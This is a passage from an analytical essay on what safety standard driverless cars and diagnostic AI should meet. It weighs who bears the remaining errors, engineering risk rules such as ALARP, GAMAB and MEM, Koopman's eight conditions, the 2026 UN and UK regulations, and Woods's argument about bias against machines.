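They could still complain if the company lied to them. In October 2025, the judge in the Benavides case sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Electrek reports that an independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. If Tesla had paid the families in full in 2019, they might never have learned about the data. Similarly, Cruise would have been wrong to leave the dragging out of its crash report even if it had already covered all of the woman's costs.

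Victims who have been fully compensated therefore still have a claim to a truthful account, and to the punishment of anyone who knowingly hides or ignores a danger. This supports adding a separate requirement without changing the permitted error rate. A company should have to keep its crash data, share it with victims and independent investigators, and name a manager who approves each release and can be prosecuted for concealing a danger. A hospital could apply the same rule to an X-ray program that makes exactly as many errors as its doctors.

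A company with a good safety record should still have to explain its accidents, because every victim equally deserves the truth. This requirement also places little burden on a safe company, which has few accidents to explain.

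## What if the remaining errors fall on different people?

Even if a company pays every victim in full, its machines can harm different people than human drivers would. Under the parity view, only the totals matter, so a machine that saves many people is acceptable even if it kills a few who would have been safe with human drivers. Some critics of driverless cars want a separate rule against shifting harm in this way.

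Suppose a city of one million people replaces all its human drivers with machines. (The numbers are invented.)

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 80 | 20 |
| People on foot | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

Everyone in the city walks about the same amount. For the 800,000 people who also travel by car, the yearly risk of dying in traffic falls from 120 in a million to 55. For the 200,000 who never use a car, it rises from 20 in a million to 30.

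### Four ways to judge the same change

The machines save 50 lives a year but raise the risk for people without cars. They are therefore acceptable to someone who counts only total harm, but not to someone who insists that no group may end up worse off.

A third approach gives priority to the worst off, so that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the priority view in 1991. The verdict depends on what "worst off" means. If it means facing the highest traffic risk, car users are the worst off both before and after the change, and the machines cut their risk by more than half. But if the people without cars are also the city's poorest, the machines add to their disadvantages.

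Even then, giving priority to the worse off does not automatically rule out the machines. Deaths among car users, including those who die on foot, fall from 96 a year to 44, while deaths among people without cars rise from 4 to 6. To reject the machines, one would have to count a death among people without cars as more than 26 times as bad as a death among car users. Only an extreme version of this priority, which ignores everyone except the worst-off group, would reject them over a single extra death in that group.

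The fourth approach is to consider what each person could accept in advance, knowing only their own risk. The 800,000 car users could accept the machines, but the other 200,000 have no selfish reason to unless the city offers them something in return, such as safer crossings.

If all one million people travelled by car equally, each person's risk would fall from 100 in a million to 50, and everyone could accept the machines. Yet 30 pedestrians would die that year, compared with 20 under human drivers. At least ten of the 30 would probably have lived if humans had been driving, and perhaps all of them would, since machines and humans make different mistakes. In some cases, such as when a car hit someone standing in plain view, the family could tell that their relative would have lived, but nobody could identify the people the machines had saved.

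These victims died because of a policy that had lowered their own risk. A rule against creating any such victims would forbid most safety measures, because even a machine that lowered everyone's risk would kill some people whom a human driver would not have hit. A workable rule therefore has to compare risks before anyone knows who will die. Under such a rule, the people without cars can still object, because the policy raised their risk from the start.

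### Koopman's children at the crossing

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues for such a rule with an extreme example. All cars in the United States become driverless overnight, and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. Every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that had just run a red light. Koopman stresses that he doesn't expect this to happen. He thinks the public would reject the cars despite the 30,000 lives saved, and would have good reason to.

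Many people will share that reaction, but several features of the example could explain it. One is that children lose more years of life, though this alone doesn't reverse the comparison. If each child loses 70 years and the average road victim today loses 40, the yearly loss still falls from 1.6 million years to 0.7 million. Another feature is that the cars drive in a way that would send a human driver to prison.

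The deaths are also identical, which suggests that someone could easily prevent them, perhaps by keeping the cars out of school zones. That would give us a third option with almost no deaths. We should be furious with a company that ignored such a fault, but that is no reason to prefer 40,000 deaths to 10,000.

Koopman's second example shows the redistribution more clearly because there is no obvious fault to repair. Wealthy robotaxi passengers face no risk, while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples and they get none of the benefit. Cars killed 7,522 pedestrians in the United States in 2022, so tripling that gives about 22,600 deaths, still far fewer than 40,000. Koopman would rule this out by requiring "No substantive increase of risk to an identifiable road user demographic". He treats this as one of several conditions that a car must meet separately, so a lower total cannot make up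 for breaking it.

Woods argues in *Robophobia* that people are irrationally biased against machines and should use them whenever they outperform humans. But he concedes that if self-driving cars reduced deaths overall but increased them for part of the population, we might reasonably decide that they were not worth having. He considers this perhaps the best reason to be wary of machines, especially when the people harmed belong to a group that has been mistreated before. His example is the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated, damaging Black men's trust in American health care.

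Woods says only that rejecting the machine might be reasonable. He doesn't specify how much extra harm to one group would justify it. He also notes that a change in who bears the errors can be a reason to favour the machine. People who suffer from human prejudice may prefer a program, and he cites research in which algorithms found disease that doctors had missed on the X-rays of underserved patients.

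### Does the rule protect an arbitrary status quo?

Refusing a machine also decides who dies. If the invented city keeps its human drivers to protect pedestrians, 50 more people die every year, and their deaths matter no less because they follow the old pattern. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of US state road safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record.

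Suppose instead that the city had always had machines, and someone proposed replacing them with human drivers. Total deaths would double, but pedestrian deaths would fall from 30 to 20. A rule against making any group worse off would forbid this change too, because more people in cars would die. Under that rule, the city would keep whichever system it had first, and it is hard to see why the order should decide whether 50 people live.

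I think this is a decisive objection to an absolute ban on raising any group's risk, but people without cars have a complaint that doesn't depend on history. They bear a risk for the sake of other people's journeys and get little in return. They could make the same complaint about human drivers, who already kill some of them. A fair response is to reduce their risk wherever this is reasonably cheap, whether a human or a machine is driving.

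Suppose slower driving near crossings would cut the machines' pedestrian deaths from 30 a year to 18, and the company needs a year to develop it. If the city admits the machines now and enforces a one-year deadline for the change, 10 more pedestrians will die that year than if it waits, but 60 fewer people will die in cars. Waiting would therefore mean 50 more deaths. It could be worthwhile only if the company would never make the change once its cars were on the road, and even then, saving 12 pedestrians a year would take more than four years to offset those deaths. A city that can enforce a deadline should not wait.

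### Which road users do driverless cars hurt?

So far, the evidence suggests that Waymo's cars don't fit Koopman's scenarios. The table covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The first two columns of figures come from Waymo. The last is a rough estimate of the figures for human drivers over the same distance, based on the rates that Teoh and colleagues found in police reports.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, injury crashes | Human drivers, Waymo's estimate | Human drivers, police-report rates |
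|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 23 |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 14 |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 14 |

Waymo estimates that injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, so all three groups gained at least as much as road users in general. These reductions are too large to be explained by chance. For cyclists, who were involved in 9 crashes, even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about a quarter of the rate Waymo estimates for human drivers.

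As with injury crashes overall, though, these reductions depend heavily on the human baseline. With the lower one, they shrink to about 70% for pedestrians, a third for cyclists and two-fifths for motorcyclists. Against that baseline, a fleet as dangerous to cyclists as human drivers would have 9 or fewer such crashes about 12% of the time. The lower baseline is probably too harsh on Waymo, because it includes suburbs where fewer people walk or cycle. Still, only the result for pedestrians is secure under both baselines.

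Teoh and colleagues' comparison, over 50 million miles, is too small to settle the question. Waymo had one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian, one with a motorcyclist and three with cyclists. The cyclist rate was 19% above the human one, but the confidence interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared eleven types of crash over 56.7 million miles and found no statistically significant increase in any of them. Some types had so few crashes that the study could have missed a moderate increase.

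None of these comparisons separates children from adults, so they could not show the pattern Koopman imagines. Teoh and colleagues mention that federal investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. A single crash can't establish a pattern, but it is a good reason to start counting children separately.

Because the other companies' mileage is missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of driverless crashes across all US companies with the mix for human drivers. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. In rear-end crashes that passed a severity test, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind.

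A type of crash can make up a larger share of the total even as it becomes less frequent. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Their rate still fell by 48%, and their share is larger only because other crashes fell by more. Similarly, Jang found that 52% of the driverless cars that crashed were empty, so anyone hurt in those crashes was outside the car. That raises outsiders' share of the injuries without putting any of them at greater risk. A rule about redistribution should therefore limit each group's risk rather than its share of the victims.

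### Which patients does a program miss?

Medicine has a clearer example of a machine that does well on average but less well for some groups. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared a program called CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 chest X-rays. The program detected three conditions about as well as the radiologists or better. But the share of sick patients it missed differed more between women and men, between Black and white patients, and between age groups than the share the radiologists missed. Across several collections of X-rays, the program tended to miss more disease in women, Black patients and adults under 40.

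The groups in the comparison with radiologists were probably tiny. If the 666 images had the same make-up as the full collection they came from, only about 36 were of Black patients and 15 of Black women. There is more data on the differences between women and men. In a large Spanish collection, the program's miss rates for the two differed by more than 5 percentage points on 31 of 48 findings, though no radiologists read those images for comparison.

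A larger gap also doesn't prove that anyone is worse off. Here are two imaginary programs that both widen the gap between women and men.

| Share of sick patients missed | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| Program A | 15% | 7% | 11% |
| Program B | 25% | 7% | 16% |

Program A is better than the radiologists for both sexes, so rejecting it because of its 8-point gap would harm women as well as men. Program B is better than the radiologists on average but misses more sick women than they do. Yang and colleagues mainly compare gaps, so we can't tell from their results whether CheXzero is more like Program A or Program B.

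Newer models may not have the same problem. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, gave three language models 286 published cases and changed only the patient's stated race and sex. They concluded that the models were biased, because 10 of 216 comparisons between racial groups were statistically significant. But at the 5% level they used, chance alone would produce about 11. Their test couldn't detect a bias that comes from the images, since those stayed the same.

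### Fewer missed cancers, more false alarms

A program can also shift harm from some patients to others by making a different type of error. In breast screening, a missed cancer harms a woman who is ill, while a false alarm worries a healthy woman and leads to unnecessary tests. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of 16 studies in which AI generally found more cancers than radiologists did but raised slightly more false alarms.

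Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer. Radiologists miss 20% of the cancers and wrongly recall 3% of the healthy women, for 12 misses and 298 false alarms. A program misses 10% and wrongly recalls 5%, for 6 misses and 497 false alarms. The program makes 503 errors to the radiologists' 310, but most women would probably accept about 33 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

Before the scan, no woman knows whether she is ill, so each can weigh both errors as risks to herself. The people without cars could not do this, because they knew in advance that they would lose. But women's risks also differ. Among women whose chance of having cancer is 1 in 1,000 instead of 6 in 1,000, there would be about 200 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, and a woman in that group might reasonably refuse that trade.

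When radiologists work with AI, they can find more cancers without raising more false alarms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that, among 463,094 women in Germany, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI support and 38.3 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, which may have affected the comparison. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, with AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

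The strongest evidence is a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that cancers appeared between screenings at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) adds that false alarms did not increase. Finding more cancers still harms some women, because some of the extra cancers would never have made them ill.

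### Separate limits for each group

Requiring a lower overall error rate is a poor way to protect a particular group. In the invented city, a standard of k = 4 would allow 25 deaths a year. A company could meet it by eliminating deaths in cars but still have 25 pedestrian deaths, more than the 20 under human drivers. Only k = 5 would guarantee that pedestrians were no worse off, but it would also exclude a machine with 20 deaths in cars and 15 on foot, which is safer than human drivers for both groups.

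A separate limit for each group avoids both mistakes:

machine's harm to the group ≤ human harm to the group ÷ k for that group

With k = 1 for each group, the city would allow up to 80 deaths in cars and 20 on foot. It would accept the machine with 20 deaths in cars and 15 on foot, and require changes to the original one, with 20 in cars and 30 on foot.

Regulators should keep the list of groups short and choose it in advance. If they test 20 independent groups and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a machine that is exactly as safe as humans for every group has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. Pedestrians, cyclists and children belong on the list because they can't easily avoid the risk and often get little of the benefit.

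Demanding full proof for each group before launch would also be too strict. At the police-report rate for cyclists, a fleet would have to drive about 60 million miles without hitting one to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. That would take a hundred cars 12 years at 50,000 miles a year each. It makes more sense to monitor injuries by group after launch and restrict the cars if one group is clearly doing worse. Once a group's record is good, as it is for pedestrians around Waymo's cars, the limit for that group places almost no burden on the company. Monitoring should still continue, because an update could raise one group's risk while the average improves.

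Hospitals have an option that cities lack, because they can choose who reads each scan. With program B, a hospital could have radiologists read women's scans and the program read men's. It would miss 20% of sick women and 7% of sick men, an average of 13.5%, which is better than using either reader for everyone. Neither group would be worse off than before. Pedestrians can't choose which car drives past them, so they depend more on someone else to enforce a limit.

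## What do engineering safety rules require of a new technology?

Regulators had to decide how much danger people should accept from railways, aircraft and chemical plants long before anyone built a driverless car. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes three kinds of rule. The first gives everyone a right to a minimum level of protection, usually by capping each person's risk. The second weighs the benefit of each precaution against its cost. The third requires state-of-the-art technology whatever the circumstances, which would mean keeping a furniture factory as clean as a medicines plant. HSE thinks each rule works badly if regulators apply it everywhere, so it combines them.

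### Caps and comparisons

The combination grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The inquiry's 1986 report recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE now treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, as normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million, it usually requires further precautions only if they are reasonably practicable. Between these levels, whoever creates a risk should make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, before exposing people to it. HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite" because most industries keep risks well below them.

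French railways use a simpler rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"). A new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one, so a new train may be worse in one respect if it is better in another.

Positive risk balance is the closest equivalent for driverless cars. A German government ethics commission adopted it in 2017, when it wrote that automated driving must promise less harm than human driving. Koopman defines it slightly more loosely, as a risk no worse than a human-driven vehicle's. Both versions turn the parity view into a rule with k at or just above 1.

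Whether a machine passes a comparison with human drivers depends on which car the humans drive. Suppose people have 4 injury crashes per million miles in the average car and 3 in a new car with modern safety features, and a machine has 3.5 in the same new car. The machine passes when compared with people in the average car but fails when compared with people in the new one. Koopman warns against the first comparison because a new robotaxi on good roads has advantages unrelated to who is driving.

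Minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM, is a German rule that sets a limit on risk without reference to the existing system. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children of about 5 to 15, which is taken to be 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technology may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year, because each person is assumed to be exposed to about twenty technologies. The European railway standard EN 50126 gives ALARP, GAMAB and MEM as examples that a railway may choose from.

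### The same roads under different rules

About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, or 1 in 8,500 of a population of about 340 million. If machines replaced every human driver and people travelled as much as before, the rules would allow very different numbers of deaths.

| Rule | Yearly risk of death | US road deaths a year | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | 1 in 8,500 | 40,000 | 1 |
| HSE's upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 | 1.2 |
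| MEM | 1 in 100,000 | 3,400 | 12 |
| HSE's level for usually doing no more | 1 in 1,000,000 | 340 | 118 |

The GAMAB figure is fairly secure, because if deaths fell to 36,000, the risk would change only to 1 in 9,400. The MEM figure depends more on its assumptions. About 1.5 in 10,000 American children aged 5 to 14 now die each year, and setting the limit at a twentieth of that rate would raise k to about 16. The choice of twenty technologies is also a convention, and with ten, k would be about 6.

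For the same machine, k can also vary by country. Great Britain has about 67 million people and about 1,600 road deaths a year. MEM would allow 670 deaths a year there, so k would be 2.4. GAMAB, by contrast, is stricter in Britain than in the United States, because a machine must be much safer to match British drivers than to match American ones. A car with a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 would pass GAMAB in the United States and fail it in Britain.

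MEM is a poor guide when a technology replaces something dangerous. A self-driving fleet that killed 10,000 Americans a year would exceed its limit by a factor of three, even though the fleet would save 30,000 lives a year. The rule makes more sense for a danger that adds to existing ones, such as a new chemical plant.

MEM can also be far too lax. If driverless cars drove 5% of the miles and were as deadly per mile as human drivers, they would cause 2,000 deaths a year, well under the 3,400 that MEM allows. They could be 70% deadlier than human drivers and still pass. A regulator can avoid this by applying the limit to somebody who rides in the cars every day rather than to the average person, who rarely does.

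### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation regulators require manufacturers to design large passenger aircraft so that each kind of catastrophic system failure happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They derived this limit from the accident record, in which passenger aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible kinds of catastrophic failure and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

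For cars, the limit on total failures makes more sense than the limit for each kind of failure. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. At an assumed average speed of 30 miles per hour, that is one death about every 3 million hours. A limit of one in ten million hours for all the car's systems together would give a k of about 3.3. Mistakenly using one in a billion as the total would give about 330.

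Even 3.3 may be too strict by aviation's reasoning. Regulators allotted aircraft systems only a tenth of the permitted accidents because pilots, weather and other causes accounted for the rest, not because they had decided that a death from a mechanical failure was worse than one from a pilot's mistake. Software that takes over the driver's job should therefore also take over the driver's share, which in cars is most of the permitted accidents.

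They also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A similar rule for a driverless fleet would apply directly to faults that its vehicles share.

### An equal rule about precautions

ALARP is the most promising of these rules for justifying a stricter standard, because it contains no separate figure for machines. Its legal meaning goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when an unsupported underground roadway collapsed. The court held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

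In HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn, the regulator told inspectors of major chemical sites how to apply this. The operator has to work out what more it could do to reduce the risk, and then explain why it hasn't done it. It must take a sensible precaution if

cost ≤ g × deaths prevented × value of preventing a death

Here g is the disproportion factor. HSE assumed that g is at least 1 in the tolerable range and rises, perhaps to 10, as the risk approaches the upper limit. In 2008, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million.

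Suppose a software repair costs £20 million to write and test, and would prevent 25 deaths over the life of a fleet of a million cars. At £1.65 million per death prevented, the benefit is about £41 million, so the company must make the repair even if g is 1. A one-day course might prevent as many deaths among a million human drivers. If it costs £200 per driver, including their time, the total is £200 million, almost five times the benefit. The rule would require the course only where the risk was high enough for g to reach about 5.

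Fleet size explains the difference. Each car or driver contributes about £41 of benefit in this example. Training is worth requiring if it costs less than £41 × g per driver, however many drivers there are. The repair costs the same for any fleet, so with g = 1 it becomes compulsory once the fleet reaches about 485,000 cars. The same rule therefore requires more precautions of a large fleet than of an equal number of human drivers, even though it counts every death equally.

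This is a good argument for strictness, but it doesn't set a value for k in advance. The machine's error rate has to fall only as far as worthwhile repairs can reduce it. If the remaining faults are expensive to fix, ALARP may require no more of the machine than of a human. The benefit also depends on whether the repair works. If the company thinks it has only a 50% chance of success, the expected benefit in the example falls to about £21 million, barely above the cost. Waymo's June update for closed freeway lanes shows that failed repairs are a realistic worry.

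Some precautions for human drivers are also easy to apply widely. A town can slow thousands of drivers with a few signs, and a carmaker can add automatic braking to every new model. The contrast with machines is strongest for skills that each person has to learn separately.

A small company might use the calculation to avoid repairs. In a fleet of 20,000 cars, the £20 million repair would prevent half a death, and the cost would be 24 times the benefit. HSE partly prevents this by requiring operators to follow at least established good practice, whatever they calculate about their own sites. Once a large company had shown how to make the repair, a regulator could expect smaller companies to make it too.

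The duty continues even as the machine's record improves. HSE expects operators to review their risks periodically, because new knowledge and cheaper technology can make further precautions practicable. A fleet that was as safe as reasonably practicable in 2026 might not be in 2030, even with the same crash rate.

### Limits on large accidents

A cap on each person's risk doesn't limit how many people may die together, so regulators also use F–N curves, which plot the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. HSE proposes that the risk from a major industrial site is intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people can be expected there more often than once in 5,000 years. This limit came from a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements.

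To extend one point to accidents of other sizes, a regulator can draw a line of the form

F(N) = C / Nᵃ

On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −a. HSE assumed a slope of −1 in its chemical guidance, while the Netherlands has used −2. The table shows what each slope would allow if both lines passed through HSE's point.

| Deaths in one accident | Slope −1 | Slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
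| 10 or more | once in 1,000 years | once in 200 years |
| 50 or more | once in 5,000 years | once in 5,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 10,000 years | once in 20,000 years |
| 500 or more | once in 50,000 years | once in 500,000 years |

With a slope of −1, accidents twice as large are allowed half as often, so the expected number of deaths they cause stays the same. With a slope of −2, they are allowed only a quarter as often, which halves the expected deaths. The steeper line is therefore stricter on larger accidents, a policy called catastrophe aversion. The chemical guidance moved away from this policy because researchers had questioned it, and inspectors were told to rely on the expected number of deaths.

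Applying the curve to a fleet takes some care because HSE meant its limit for a single site. In a country with 1,000 sites at the limit, such an accident would happen every five years on average. A nationwide fleet under the same limit would need to have large accidents 1,000 times less often than all those sites combined.

The regulator would also have to define what counts as a single accident. If a bad update killed 50 people in 50 cities on the same morning, counting each crash separately would put 50 small accidents on the curve and hide the connection between them. It makes more sense to count them as one accident, because they have one cause. Human drivers could easily meet a limit on accidents of that size, since they almost never kill 50 people at once, but a fleet's operator might have to spend a lot on staged updates to meet it.

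### Koopman's eight conditions

Carmakers usually work with a safety standard that has no numerical threshold. ISO 26262, the main international standard for safety in vehicle electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society's moral standards make unacceptable. US recalls work in a similar way. Koopman objects that a recall needs an identifiable defect, so the car with the worst crash rate can stay on the market if nobody can find out what is wrong with it. He imagines a fleet that drives like the average 18-year-old. It might have no particular fault that would justify a recall, yet it would make the roads more dangerous, since most human drivers are older and safer.

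He therefore wants a driverless car to meet at least eight conditions. A comparison with human drivers shows how unevenly they would apply.

| What Koopman requires of the car | Do human drivers as a group meet it? |
|---|---|
| Causes no more harm than comparable human-driven vehicles | Yes, by definition |
| Avoids crashes as well as a competent commercial driver | Probably not |
| Doesn't substantively increase the risk to any group of road users | Yes, by definition |
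| Has no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall | No equivalent |
| Obeys road rules unless circumstances justify an exception | No, many people speed |
| Never drives in a way that could cost a human their licence | No |
| Conforms to industry standards for safety and security | No equivalent |
| Doesn't increase the harm from transport as a whole | Yes, by definition |

Koopman takes the approach from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it satisficing. A design has to be good enough in every respect, and further improvement in one cannot make up for failure in another. For example, people in a sealed room need both air and water, and extra air does not help someone dying of thirst. Once a car meets every condition, Koopman sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect.

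Driverless cars could have a lower death rate per mile than human drivers and still fail the condition about transport as a whole. If they have 20% fewer deaths per mile but cheap rides increase the miles driven by 30%, total deaths rise by 4%, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. A reader of Koopman's essay replied that people value the extra trips, and that society accepts some deaths for the sake of travel by not enforcing a 40 mile-per-hour limit on interstate highways. This is a good objection to using total deaths as an absolute limit, but it is weaker when the extra passengers come from buses and trains, which would have taken them to the same places more safely.

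A more general objection is that the conditions can keep out a car that would save many lives. Imagine a fleet that cuts US road deaths from 40,000 to 20,000 a year but often blocks fire engines, which leads to 200 further deaths. It would save 19,800 lives a year and still fail the conditions. Requiring a car to meet all eight conditions also makes failure more likely, since a car with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one has only a 43% chance of meeting them all.

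Koopman answers that a single total lets one group's safety concerns override another's. He asks whether preventing a passenger's death would entitle a company to let its cars ignore some red lights. He accepts that fewer lives might be saved at first, and expects public acceptance to start with cars that meet the other conditions. If people would otherwise ban the cars after a scandal, requiring those conditions could save more lives in the long run. But this prediction about the public doesn't show that refusing the fleet would be right if people were willing to have it.

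His conditions are more convincing when they reveal harm that isn't in the crash record. A car that runs red lights without hitting anyone may have been lucky, and a regulator shouldn't wait for a crash before acting. When the harm is already counted in the total, as with the 200 deaths in the example, a deadline for repairs is again better than keeping the fleet off the road, which would cause about 100 times as many deaths as the fault does.

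### What do the 2026 rules require?

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the two versions as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the January draft combined two of the older ideas, that the system must be free of unreasonable risk and that it must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

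The UN regulations for automated driving systems (ADS) are strict mainly about how manufacturers show that a car is safe. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system and must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough. They must also show that their simulations are credible, store driving data, and report on performance after launch. The regulations depend more on these duties than on tests with a pass mark, according to a session report in the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission behind the rules.

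The human benchmark is still vague. A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls it a "general concept" and leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies the concept. One company could compare its car with a model of a reference driver and another could use a list of good driving behaviours, so two cars could pass under different benchmarks.

A country can decline to adopt the global technical regulation if it gives written notice of its reasons, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that China has published its own mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, also require freedom from "unreasonable safety risks". Their annexes suggest a figure of about one death per ten million hours of operation, the same as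 aviation's total for system failures. This figure is indicative and drawn from accident data, and manufacturers may use other measures.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to frame its safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be. A car can meet one requirement and fail the other. If careful drivers crash half as often as average ones, as in the earlier invented example, a car with 30% fewer crashes than average would improve road safety but still be refused authorisation. A car that matched careful drivers could fail the second requirement if enough people switched to it from trains.

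*Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's June consultation on its draft principles, proposes the lowest safety level the Act allows, that of a careful and competent driver. It says this is already above the average, because the average includes drunk and distracted people. It also argues that nobody has defined a higher level, and that going beyond the international rules would delay cars that might save lives. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher standard and others because they doubted that the cars could meet it.

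The draft has no numerical target. British trials are too small to show a difference in crashes, police records are unreliable in some regions, and the crash figures would arrive after the minister had to decide. The government would instead assess behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, in which the benchmark is a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Judging by behaviour has the same weakness as any driving test, which makes the yearly monitoring that the Act requires especially important.

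Under the draft, cars should also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which is a version of Koopman's condition about groups. Koopman's condition rules out only a substantive increase, and the draft's wording also allows small ones.

### Would human drivers pass?

On paper, Britain already holds people to the standard it proposes for machines. Its road traffic law defines careless driving as driving that falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver. But Britain enforces the standard differently for people and machines. A person can pass a short test and then drive badly for years before anyone notices, while a company must prove in advance that its car meets the standard and keep proving it.

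Human driving never went through an approval like this. If a company proposed it today, with 40,000 American deaths a year, the risk would exceed HSE's upper limit and be 12 times MEM's. Opponents of strict standards can fairly raise this against anyone who cites the rules as proof that machines must be safer. Most of the numbers began as descriptions of risks people already put up with, such as the accident rate of early airliners or the risk at Canvey Island. A regulator can use them to learn what level of risk is customary, but needs a separate reason to require that level.

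One possible reason is that rejecting a new machine is much easier than banning an established practice. Tens of millions of Americans could not get to work if the government banned human driving, whereas most cities still manage without robotaxis. But this explains only why regulators don't ban human drivers, and it doesn't justify rejecting a machine that would do less harm.

ALARP gives a better reason, because it bases each demand on what the precaution costs and how many deaths it prevents. Regulators would have to apply it to human driving too. About 12,000 people a year die in US crashes that involve a drunk driver. Suppose a sensor that stops drunk people from starting a car adds $200 to each of the 16 million new vehicles sold every year and, once all cars have it, prevents half of those deaths. It would cost about $530,000 per death prevented, and the US Department of Transportation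 values preventing a death at more than $13 million. A regulator who required robotaxi companies to make every repair that costs this little per death prevented, but left the sensor optional, would be applying ALARP to robotaxis and not to human drivers.

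## How much of the demand for safer machines is bias?

A regulator who demands worthwhile precautions from robotaxi companies but not from human drivers may be biased against machines. A demand is biased if people want it for reasons other than the harm a machine does or the evidence about that harm. Thin evidence and shared faults can justify some strictness, but people might want it for other reasons, or want far more of it than the good reasons support.

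### The case against "robophobia"

The legal scholar Woods calls bias against machines robophobia and finds it on roads and in hospitals, courts, offices and armies. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the governor stopped the company's tests there but changed no policy over the 1,010 people who died in crashes with human drivers in the state that year. Amazon abandoned a hiring program that favoured men and kept its human screeners, though none of the press reports Woods cites showed that the program was more biased than the screeners. In a survey, judges assigned more responsibility to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one for the same conduct, and awarded higher damages.

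Woods argues that the usual explanations for these reactions don't justify them. The complaint that people can't see how an algorithm decides also applies to human judges, who often give no reasons, and the reasons people do give may not be the real ones. Airline passengers who fear losing control to a machine have already handed control to somebody else. Distrust caused by unfamiliarity should fade with use, yet contact with an algorithm can increase distrust because people see more of its mistakes. Disgust at humanlike robots and overconfidence in human judgement explain some of the hostility, but neither is evidence of how well the machine works.

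Woods accepts the parity view but adds an allowance for progress. He thinks we should use even a machine that is worse than a human if we are confident that it will soon be better. His example is a self-driving car that is 20% worse than human drivers but would improve quickly once it was in wide use. This argument works only if wide use causes the improvement. If the company could improve the car just as fast with safety drivers on board, an early release would injure people without speeding up the improvement. Woods also suggests reversing the burden of proof, so that machines get driving licences by default and humans have to apply for a non-standard one.

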